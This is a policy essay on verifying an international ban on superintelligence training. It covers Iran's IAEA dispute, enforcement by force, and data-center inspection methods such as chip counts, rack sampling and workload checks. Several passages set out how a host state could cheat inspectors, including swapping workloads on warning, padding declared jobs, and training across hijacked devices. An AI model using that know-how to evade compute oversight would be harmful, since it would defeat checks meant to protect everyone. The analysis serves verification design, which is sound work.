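The IAEA also knows almost nothing about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and that inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. The IAEA reported in November 2026 that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium. In the same report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. This means the agency lacked information, not that it had found Iran building a bomb. Grossi told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants.

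Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could not return until the war was over for good, and suggested that the IAEA's request was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). That suspicion isn't absurd after what happened in Iraq, and accurate inspection reports on the damage would interest anyone planning another strike. But Iran might also want to hide its uranium, and outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more.

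The dispute was still deadlocked in early December. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not ask to see attacked facilities until it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Members of parliament have drafted bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a senior lawmaker told the Fars news agency that parliament would pass one quickly if the state decided to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry said Iran had not decided to withdraw. On December 1 Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement and would continue its naval blockade, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*.

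Iran accepted the most detailed inspections of recent times, but it lost the promised benefits when a stronger party changed its mind, and its inspected sites were later attacked. Iran was not blameless, and the IAEA had good grounds for its 2025 finding against it. Even so, a government considering inspections of its data centers would notice what happened. An inspector's list of sites, with the location and number of chips at each, could also serve as a list of targets.

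### The power to contest a finding

Iraq and Iran are extreme cases, so they cannot show whether arms-control agreements usually give inspectors more power than they give the inspected. In June 2026 a small team tried to find out at the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, an online weekend event announced in Apart Research's *Frontier AI governance in the Global South*. One member of the team coded 128 agreements from the Uppsala database, the collection that Miars and colleagues used for their intensity scores. The coding covered three things:

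- access, meaning the authority to see and inspect
- burden, meaning the weight of reporting and other duties
- recourse, meaning the ability to challenge a finding

Access and burden rose almost together across the agreements, and recourse lagged behind both. The team concluded that verification regimes became better at extracting compliance but not at letting the inspected side respond. Like Miars and colleagues, it found weaker inspections in agreements among many states, though these agreements gave members more room for consultation. The team fears that an "IAEA for AI" would give most countries a seat and a complaints procedure but leave the real authority with the states that own the chips.

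The connection between access and burden is less alarming than it sounds, because the two would rise together even in a perfectly fair treaty. A state that admits inspectors nearly always has to report what they are coming to check. New START combined deep access with heavy reporting duties, and both applied equally to Russia and the United States. The lag in recourse is more interesting, but a treaty's text may understate how much recourse a state has. A government can lobby the IAEA's Board, reject individual inspectors or leave, and Russia suspended its participation in New START.

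The coding also recorded whether a mechanism existed, but not whom it affected. The team acknowledged that the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks almost mild by this measure, although it is one of the clearest cases of unequal treatment. To correct for that, the team added two sensible questions, whether states had really consented and whether they could leave without losing everything, and answered them by judgment instead of counting. But the claim that verification has historically concentrated power comes mostly from these judgments about the history, and one person's weekend of coding can give it only modest support.

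### The dilemma of strength

Past regimes could stay mild partly because the world survived violators such as North Korea, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that a single superintelligence would kill everyone. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four more countries (India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea) have built nuclear weapons, or about one every 14.5 years. By a rough calculation, if violators of a ban on superintelligence succeeded at the same steady rate, the ban would have about a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 80. Of the four countries, only North Korea had joined the treaty before it built its bomb, but a ban would have to stop non-members too.

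An advocate could accept rules as weak as those for nuclear weapons and expect them to fail within a few decades. Wasil comes close to this when he says that compliance with international agreements always rises and falls, and that the aim should be to gain time for safety research instead of permanent delay. Or they could demand rules that nobody can break, which means someone must be ready to use force against governments that try. That would be a much greater power over weaker states than any inspectorate has held.

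In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing a ban might take force. They argue that this should rarely be necessary, because no leader who understood the danger would want to build a superintelligence. They suspect that people who expect cheating imagine a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They consider those odds wildly wrong. If some government believed those odds anyway, an alliance of frightened great powers could make clear that it would defend itself. As a last resort the allies might need military force, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

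Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, does not regard such force as tyranny. He argues that laws rest on violence, but that people in a well-run state can predict and avoid it, knowing, for example, that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. He wants governments to gather the expensive chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of data centers and to run them only under international supervision. He adds that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

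He also wants the threat against illegal data centers stated plainly, because wars have started when a government misread a warning. He thinks Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait partly because of such a misunderstanding.

### Whether June 2025 is a precedent

The strikes on Iran fit Yudkowsky's standard badly. Trump had given Iran about 60 days to make a deal, and the bombing began on the 61st, so Iran did have some warning. But the two governments had scheduled another round of talks for June 15, and inspectors were due at Isfahan the day the bombing began. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on enrichment, so Iran had no rule specifying how much would bring an attack.

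No treaty body ordered the strikes, and the Security Council had not authorized them. Grossi told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and his agency's statute. Israel, which started the bombing, has never joined the treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Two powerful states used force against a weaker one because they judged it dangerous. Critics fear that a ban would be enforced in this way, which is quite different from the lawful force that Yudkowsky describes.

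Force also damaged the inspections it was supposed to back up. Before the strikes, inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had, but afterward they did not know where it was. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned, may have had a similar effect. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, which the inspectors at Tuwaitha then missed.

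Advocates of a ban have a reasonable answer to part of this. An AI treaty could state in advance what would trigger an attack and who would decide on it. Bombing a data center would also destroy chips that are hard to replace as long as suppliers cooperate with the treaty, whereas uranium can survive in a tunnel. But the government could still hide its remaining chips and expel the inspectors, and the allies would then know less about its AI work than before the attack.

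### Force against nuclear-armed states

The states that Israel and the United States attacked over their nuclear programs had no nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky considers the harder case of a state that has them. He imagines North Korea, with about 50 nuclear weapons, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center. He would have diplomats say that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the data center with conventional weapons if it stays open. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons if the two countries had to carry out the threat, because its leaders know how that would end for them. He opposes the enforcers using nuclear weapons first.

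He may be right about the retaliation. Ukraine struck Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But no state has bombed a nuclear-armed country to make it abandon a program that its leaders considered vital. The Soviet Union hinted in 1969 that it might strike China's nuclear sites, but it did not. The Clinton administration decided against striking North Korea in 1994, when the country had at most enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

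Critics also doubt that the great powers would share the fear the plan depends on. Washington and Moscow both expected to lose a nuclear war, but many officials and executives think that whoever builds superintelligence first will win, and they will act on that belief even if it is mistaken. They also would not be very impressed by enforcement threats from governments that often announce red lines and then retreat.

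The United States and China matter most because they have the most advanced AI companies and large nuclear arsenals. Nobody could credibly threaten to bomb an American or Chinese data center, so a ban could bind these two countries only if they wanted it to. In practice, force could be used only against weaker countries. This would repeat the inequality of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unless the great powers put their own chips under the same supervision, as Yudkowsky's proposal requires. If they did, the ban would be fairer than the treaty, since no country would have the right to keep what the others had renounced.

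Someone would still have to decide when to strike. If the Security Council decided, each permanent member could veto strikes on itself and its friends. The JCPOA avoided this problem for sanctions by restoring them unless the Council voted otherwise, though Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions. It is hard to imagine the permanent members accepting the same rule for air strikes on their own territory. The Soviet Union objected when Baruch proposed punishment without a veto in 1946. A coalition could avoid the veto by acting without the Council, but a weaker country could then appeal only to the governments preparing to bomb it.

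## What inspectors could check at a data center

An AI prohibition needs a way to find out what a suspect data center is doing without bombing it, which would destroy the evidence along with the chips. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that monitoring data centers would resemble the three arms-control regimes in the ways that kept those regimes mild. The two most important here are that inspectors mostly examined objects instead of people and that hosts could hide almost everything unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors could work in the same way if they came to count chips, but this would be much harder if they had to establish what the chips were computing.

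### Beside a reactor, a factory and a missile base

| | Power reactor | Chemical plant | Missile base | Large AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View from a satellite | Unmistakable | Like many other factories | Silos stand out | Big halls with cooling plant and heavy power lines |
| Electricity | Produces about 1,000 megawatts | Varies, and reveals little about the product | Uses little | Uses tens to hundreds of megawatts |
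| Suppliers | A few makers of fuel | Many sellers of common chemicals | The country's own arms industry | A handful of chip companies |
| Usual owner | A state or a regulated utility | A private company | The armed forces | A private company |
| What a violation looks like | Missing or undeclared uranium or plutonium | A forbidden chemical or its residue | One warhead too many | A forbidden calculation |

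In the first three rows, data centers look easy to inspect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think a site with computing power equivalent to more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000. It also helps that a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine needed to produce them. China is building its own supply chain, which could make the chips harder to track.

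The comparison breaks down in the last row. Sarin left traces in Kurdish soil for four years, and enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton cloth. A training run leaves an electricity bill and a file of weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a chocolate bar.

Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who studied how easily outsiders can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. Missile silos are distinctive and separate from the rest of the economy, so states can check on them without learning much else. Biotechnology is at the other extreme, because the same fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a germ weapon, and the factory around it is full of legitimate secrets.

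Daley places AI data centers between missile silos and fermenters, because the building is distinctive but the work inside is ambiguous. A treaty that limited the number of data centers would therefore be fairly easy to check. An AI prohibition that let companies keep running existing models would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to determine what the computers were doing.

Andrew Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a rival needs to confirm that a country is complying also reveals that country's weaknesses. The problem is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side. Data centers fit this description well. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites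 do work for the intelligence services.

New START avoided this problem because a warhead under a cover still counts as one warhead. The nearest equivalent for a data center is the chip-hour, meaning one chip working for one hour. An inspector who knew how many chip-hours a site had available, and how many its lawful work had used, would not need to know much about the work. But it is hard to establish how many chip-hours the lawful work used when the host may be lying.

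### What an inspector could do now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips in a data center and install cameras to check that none leave. They could compare serial numbers with the owner's register and the manufacturer's sales records. They could also seal the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers, so that nobody could remove or rewire chips without leaving a sign. IAEA inspectors use similar methods to monitor fuel rods.

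Inspectors can also be sure that a chip without power computes nothing. As a fallback, Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify well enough, and inspectors or instruments would confirm that the chips stay off. If the verification technology were too weak, owners would lose the use of their chips, and everyone who relies on AI services would lose those services.

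An inspector standing next to a running chip learns almost nothing about its calculations, because the fans and lights look the same whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. The operator can show a log of the chip's work, but the operator produced that log and could have falsified it.

Outside measurements could help inspectors tell whether chips are training a model or answering users. Thousands of chips training a model together must exchange corrections to its weights at every step. For a model with a trillion weights, that is about a terabyte per step at one byte per correction, while 100,000 words of answers per second come to less than a megabyte. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text but not the corrections.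 They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any of the owner's code.

Researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower links, and the limit would have to be tightened each time. Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity readings alone could distinguish training from other work, because a state trying to cheat could disguise its pattern of power use.

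### Sixty racks

Inspectors could not check everything in a large data center, so they would check a random sample. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in 3,125 racks of 32, and inspectors can tell whether any rack they examine is being used to break the rules. If a share *p* of the racks is being used this way, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for missiles under New START.

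If 5% of the racks are in violation, inspectors who check 60 racks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% are, the chance is about 6%. In a data center with 3,125 racks, 0.1% is about three racks, and inspectors would need to check nearly 2,000 racks on a single visit to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three.

Even three racks are a concern, because they hold 96 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the amount of training that their draft forbids. At that rate, 96 would take about four months. Inspectors who checked 60 racks once a week during those four months would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the three. Daily checks would raise the chance above 99%. Frequent small checks would therefore work better than a rare large one, provided the operator could not predict them.

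The assumption that inspectors can recognize a violation is the weak point. If they recognize only half the violations they look at, 60 checks in the 5% case detect a violation about 78% of the time instead of 95%. An operator with a few minutes' warning could also stop the forbidden program and start an innocent one while the inspectors were still at the gate, whereas a missile crew could do very little in the hour it had.

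Inspectors can deal with the second problem by sampling past records. The operator would record what every chip does and hand over a digital fingerprint of each record as it is made. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that does not reveal the record's contents but changes completely if anyone alters them. The inspectors would later choose some hours at random and ask for the full records, which would have to match the fingerprints. As with Russian missiles, the hosts would commit to an answer before they knew which item the inspectors would choose.

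### Checking the calculation

A matching fingerprint shows that the operator has not changed the record since the fingerprint was taken, but the record could have been false from the start. Workload verification means checking what computation the chips are performing, ideally without seeing the code or data. One method is to rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. If they agree, the operator probably did that work, and inspectors can subtract its chip-hours from the total. If the verified work accounts for all but a few of the chip-hours, too few are left for a forbidden training run.

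Inspectors who repeat a computation to check it may get a slightly different result even if the operator was honest, because chips round numbers and combine them in varying order. The inspectors also need the code and data, so they need computers that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". An operator could also cheat by declaring an inefficient program that seems to need all the chips, doing the work faster with an efficient one, and using the time saved for something else.

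Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, respond to such tricks by combining methods. They interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent layers. Each could in principle detect cheating if the others failed:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | The chip's maker might have built in a back door, and old chips may need replacing |
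| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Nobody has solved how to detect code written to fool the test |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
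| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The technical layers would examine machines, much like the cameras and seals that the IAEA already uses. The last three layers would examine people, and governments could introduce them soonest. Baker and colleagues warn that better lie-detection technology would be open to abuse, and that verification in general could concentrate information and power if governments did not restrain it. They would monitor only computations that use thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve any use of the equipment to shut chips down.

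A treaty made in December 2026 would have to rely mostly on physical access and on people. Baker and colleagues found that the on-chip and off-chip layers will probably remain possible to evade until engineers make substantial progress. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they reviewed would take years to develop, though they guessed that one type of secure add-on device could be ready for testing in less than two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip security features that could resist a competent government, and their best estimate was two to five more years. No government is known to have used any of this equipment for a treaty.

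Some parts of a verification system already exist. Recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps a program's data encrypted from the owner of the machine. That may be enough to protect less sensitive work, but probably not a secret that a foreign intelligence service badly wants. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that a full system could withstand a determined state.

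The number of people working on the problem is small but growing. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya reports that about 40 people attended what he calls the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The program included confidential computing, repeated computation and sensors.

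### Who would go where

The MIRI draft contains the most detailed access rules. It forbids any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Companies had already exceeded that limit by 2025, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not be overseen.

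The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each country would list its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. Owners would keep their data centers but would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Monitoring at the declared sites would be continuous and could include resident inspectors, cameras, sensors and devices that let the treaty's governing council switch chips off remotely.

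Before a training run that needs approval, the operator would show the inspectors all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. Arms inspectors under the three regimes never had to approve a factory's next batch. The nearest precedents Scher and colleagues offer are domestic. American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors on site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

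For undeclared sites, the draft borrows the name and some of the substance of the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, compared with 108 under the convention. During that time, officials from another country could search people as well as vehicles leaving it, which the convention does not allow. Each country could receive at most 20 such inspections a year, and the host would have to approve the inspectors. The governing council, at first just the United States and China, would also have to approve each inspection by consensus. Either could therefore veto an inspection of itself, which an accused state cannot do under the convention. This would make the draft more lenient toward the two countries most able to build superintelligence than toward others.

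Scher and colleagues presumably expect Washington and Beijing to rely on their own spies, and the draft protects that spying. Inspectors would have less physical access to military and intelligence data centers, which would get more automated monitoring instead. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might see this as unfair. Inspectors would still have to confirm that no forbidden training was going on at these sites, so they would not have a complete exemption like the one the United States has under its Additional Protocol.

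Plan A would rely more on tracking. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would aim to track 98.5% of chips through audited facilities called "whitesites". The plan allows one to two years to develop verification technology that does not depend on trust, and assumes about ten years before anyone could build significant computing power that governments cannot track. Tracking 98.5% of chips would leave 15,000 of every million unaccounted for. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, 15,000 H100s in one place could reach the draft's forbidden level of training in about 19 hours. This is a worst case, since the missing chips would probably be scattered, but it shows why a total ban needs better tracking than a slowdown does.

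Leklem and Maheshwari, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala, propose a new agency that would mainly do continuous monitoring. It would combine data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services with measurements that companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would also go to a site if the data looked odd or a member state asked. An anomaly in computing power would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another by name. Reluctance to make such accusations is probably why challenge inspections have gone unused for 29 years. But somebody would still have to decide in advance what counts as an anomaly, and false alarms at a rival's military data center could be dangerous.

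Inspection agencies may also have trouble finding staff. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection rules still mostly work, but AI changes so much within 6 to 24 months that rules for AI inspections would need constant revision.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. One of their ideas is a mutually verified data center. If both sides can examine the site from the start, neither has to trust equipment that the other installed alone. The site could run sensitive work under joint supervision or repeat samples of work done elsewhere. Each side would still worry that the other had hidden something in the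 hardware, just as Americans and Russians worried about each other's satellite receivers.

### What the host could hide

Managed access would be harder to arrange in a data center than in a factory, because the same chip's memory may hold both what the inspectors need to check and what the owner wants to hide.

Model weights need the strongest protection, because a spy who copied them would have the whole product. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a facility. The slow external links that stop chips from training together would also slow the theft of a large file.

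Trade secrets are harder to protect. A method that took a company a year to find may fit into a few sentences, which an inspector could memorize. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors review code and data on site, under supervision and with a log of everything they look at. That should limit copying, but inspectors could still remember what they saw. If Leklem and Maheshwari are right about pay, the best inspectors would also be the people the company's competitors most want to hire.

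The MIRI draft also requires its technical agency to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. Yet inspectors on a challenge inspection may tell the governing council only what is relevant to the agreement. The two rules can coexist if the agency collects very little. Otherwise, a German company's chip registers and training plans would go to Washington and Beijing. The IAEA's rules are much more protective, since its inspectors may not share what they learn with other governments.

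Even harmless data can reveal secrets when combined. Daley notes that regular reports of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers are. Better AI would extract more from the same data, including old data that an agency had kept. He therefore wants a system that can prove to the inspected side what it collected and disclosed, and that separates its finding on compliance from everything else. Without such a system, he expects a vicious circle in which a host afraid of spying gives less access, and its rival becomes less certain and asks for more, which makes the host more afraid.

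Customers' data matter most for civil liberties because customers, unlike the data center's owner, have not agreed to inspection. Inspectors looking for large training runs could limit themselves to checking chip counts, power readings and traffic volumes, which would not show what any person typed.

They could do so only while training was the main danger. If an existing model can do dangerous work, such as research on a stronger successor, a treaty would have to govern how people use it. Scher and colleagues accept that this would require more invasive measures and are unsure how hard monitoring would be. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously have such abilities, but that judgment quickly became dated. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international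 coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

A person or program would have to examine the requests themselves to tell a forbidden research project from a student's homework. AI companies already scan conversations for people trying to make biological weapons, but the results of these checks would serve an international treaty, and governments would have a reason to demand them. I think this is where the fourth premise is most at risk. Arms control has good precedents for counting chips but none for reading what millions of people ask a machine.

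### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a National Institute for Public Policy paper, that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare the noncompliance they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating during the Cold War. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain from anything that slowed the United States.

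They also doubt that there is anything to inspect. The same model, they write, can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say an AI system wrote most of the section containing this passage and that they then edited it. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking machines, cloud services and skilled people.

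The phishing example is right about the use of a model and supports the worry about monitoring requests, but it does not apply to a large training run, which ties up thousands of chips for weeks. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on controlling hardware. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors should be able to count them, and if they cannot, the export controls will fail as well. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence that the controls can be evaded is therefore a problem for both plans. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with misrepresenting where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would go, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls do have the advantage of not needing China's consent.

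Governments verify arms-control agreements because they expect each other to cheat, so a history of cheating counts most heavily against agreements without verification. The Soviet Union's worst known violation was a huge germ-weapons program under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The INF Treaty and the two START treaties, which had inspections, have a much better record. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that data centers are harder to inspect than missiles, and for now they are right.

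The objection that countries differ in the rule of law is strongest against monitoring methods that depend on people. An American engineer who discovered a secret training run could go to a journalist, a court or Congress. A Chinese engineer who did so would risk prison and might put relatives in danger. The MIRI draft provides for asylum for whistleblowers and their families, but getting out of China could be difficult. Whistleblowers and interviews would therefore reveal more about the United States than about China. Technical monitoring methods would have to correct that imbalance, and they are not ready.

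The imbalance is smaller than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, because American law can also excuse the United States from its treaty duties, as when Congress let the president refuse chemical weapons inspections. China would have its own suspicions. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, and most of their draft follows from that expectation. They also concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the draft. That will seem absurd to a reader who thinks the danger of superintelligence is small, but it may not to someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, as Scher and colleagues do for the sake of argument.

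It is unclear how far Chinese leaders share that fear. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to write rules that suit Beijing and spread American technology. After the meetings of summer 2026, including the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described China's ambition to build an alternative AI governance structure.

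The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The dialogue is not known to have produced any plan for the two countries to inspect each other's data centers.

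IFP wants Washington to use these talks to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress. Daley similarly proposes that agencies, laboratories and chipmakers jointly test what monitoring systems can detect and what they leak. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He wants much shorter testing cycles for AI. These might begin with parallel national tests or unofficial exercises, before either government commits to a position on a treaty.

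## When monitoring would have to reach beyond large sites

Checking large data centers is enough to enforce an AI prohibition only while dangerous training requires a large data center. Each year researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, and chipmakers sell more computation for the same money. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent, that monitoring data centers would resemble arms inspections, could therefore be true when a treaty took effect and false a few years later, once the prohibited training could be done in an office or a home.

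### Why the same model gets cheaper to train

The usual estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and colleagues. They compared models built between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. Scher and colleagues express this as a threefold reduction each year.

The estimate is rough. Ho's plausible range runs from five to 14 months per halving, so a hundredfold fall could take anywhere from just under three years to nearly eight. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry that a treaty body might get little warning of the next such jump. But the trend comes from years when companies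 were spending more and more on research, and a treaty that closed their laboratories would presumably slow it.

Cheaper chips add to the effect. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, says the price of a given amount of chip computation falls by about 30% a year. With the threefold annual fall in the computation needed, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $300,000 in four years.

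The MIRI draft lets people keep 16 H100 chips without monitoring, because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the forbidden amount of training. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection:

| Years of unrestricted progress | Largest cluster that could go unmonitored | Who would come under the rules |
|---|---|---|
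| 0 | 16 H100s | Companies, universities and a few rich hobbyists |
| 1 | 5 H100s | Small startups and research groups |
| 2 | 2 H100s | Engineers with a few chips of their own |
| 3 | Less than one H100 | Anyone who owns an H100 |
| 5 | About 7% of an H100 | Owners of the best gaming computers |

The last row is based on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with about a twelfth of an H100's speed. It has too little memory to train a large model well, so home computers would probably matter later than the table shows. Even so, a limit that affected almost no private individuals at first could affect many within one or two presidential terms.

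### Small clusters

The MIRI draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is more than a home internet connection provides. Its threshold is sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that nobody would cross it by owning a few old game consoles. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of perhaps eight unmonitored H100s in If Anyone Builds It's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*. Nine would cost at least $270,000. They admit that people would lose something under this rule, but think that setting the limit too low would only hamper some interesting projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone.

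At first, the owners affected would mostly be institutions such as university departments, hospitals, startups and film studios. They would still own their chips, but the government would usually move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into larger monitored facilities. The owners would then use their chips over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

Finding these clusters would be harder. Scher and colleagues rated which tools would help a government find clusters of each size within its own borders:

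| Cluster size, in H100s | Target for finding them all | Tools rated very useful |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | First day | Satellites, mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 1,000 | 10 days | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 100 days | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
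| 16 | Two years | Mandatory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | Never | None |

Satellites and electricity readings can reveal large sites, but to find a hundred chips, officials would rely partly on undercover agents posing as buyers or sellers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips. Enforcement at this scale would be more like policing cocaine than policing Xanax, Alexander's example, although there would be far fewer suspects and each chip would cost as much as a car.

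Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. By comparison, states get four months' warning when the IAEA's Board extends the Additional Protocol's technical lists. Scher and colleagues already think the limit might have to fall to eight.

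### Phones and laptops

Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Hundreds of small chips are much less useful than one large chip with the same total speed, because they have little memory and slow connections. The largest training run so far on widely scattered machines reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips. Alexander thinks that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist that many devices.

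Plan A's fallback would apply if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double from its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Governments would then cap sales and let companies trade the permits, or require new chips that cannot train AI, or both. He says nobody would lose a laptop or need a license to buy one. Buyers might pay a tax until the redesigned chips arrived.

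This fallback depends on how much hardware people own, but better algorithms could reduce the share of devices needed even if nobody bought another phone. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the share needed to train a model of the same ability would fall from 5–10% of today's devices to about 1% after two years and about 0.1% after four. With several billion devices in use, 0.1% is still several million, but criminals have hijacked that many before, when the Conficker worm infected millions of computers in 2008 and 2009. Hijacked phones would be very poorly suited to training a model, and slow links might make the attempt fail. Even so, a government that wanted to protect against this would have to track progress in algorithms as well as device sales.

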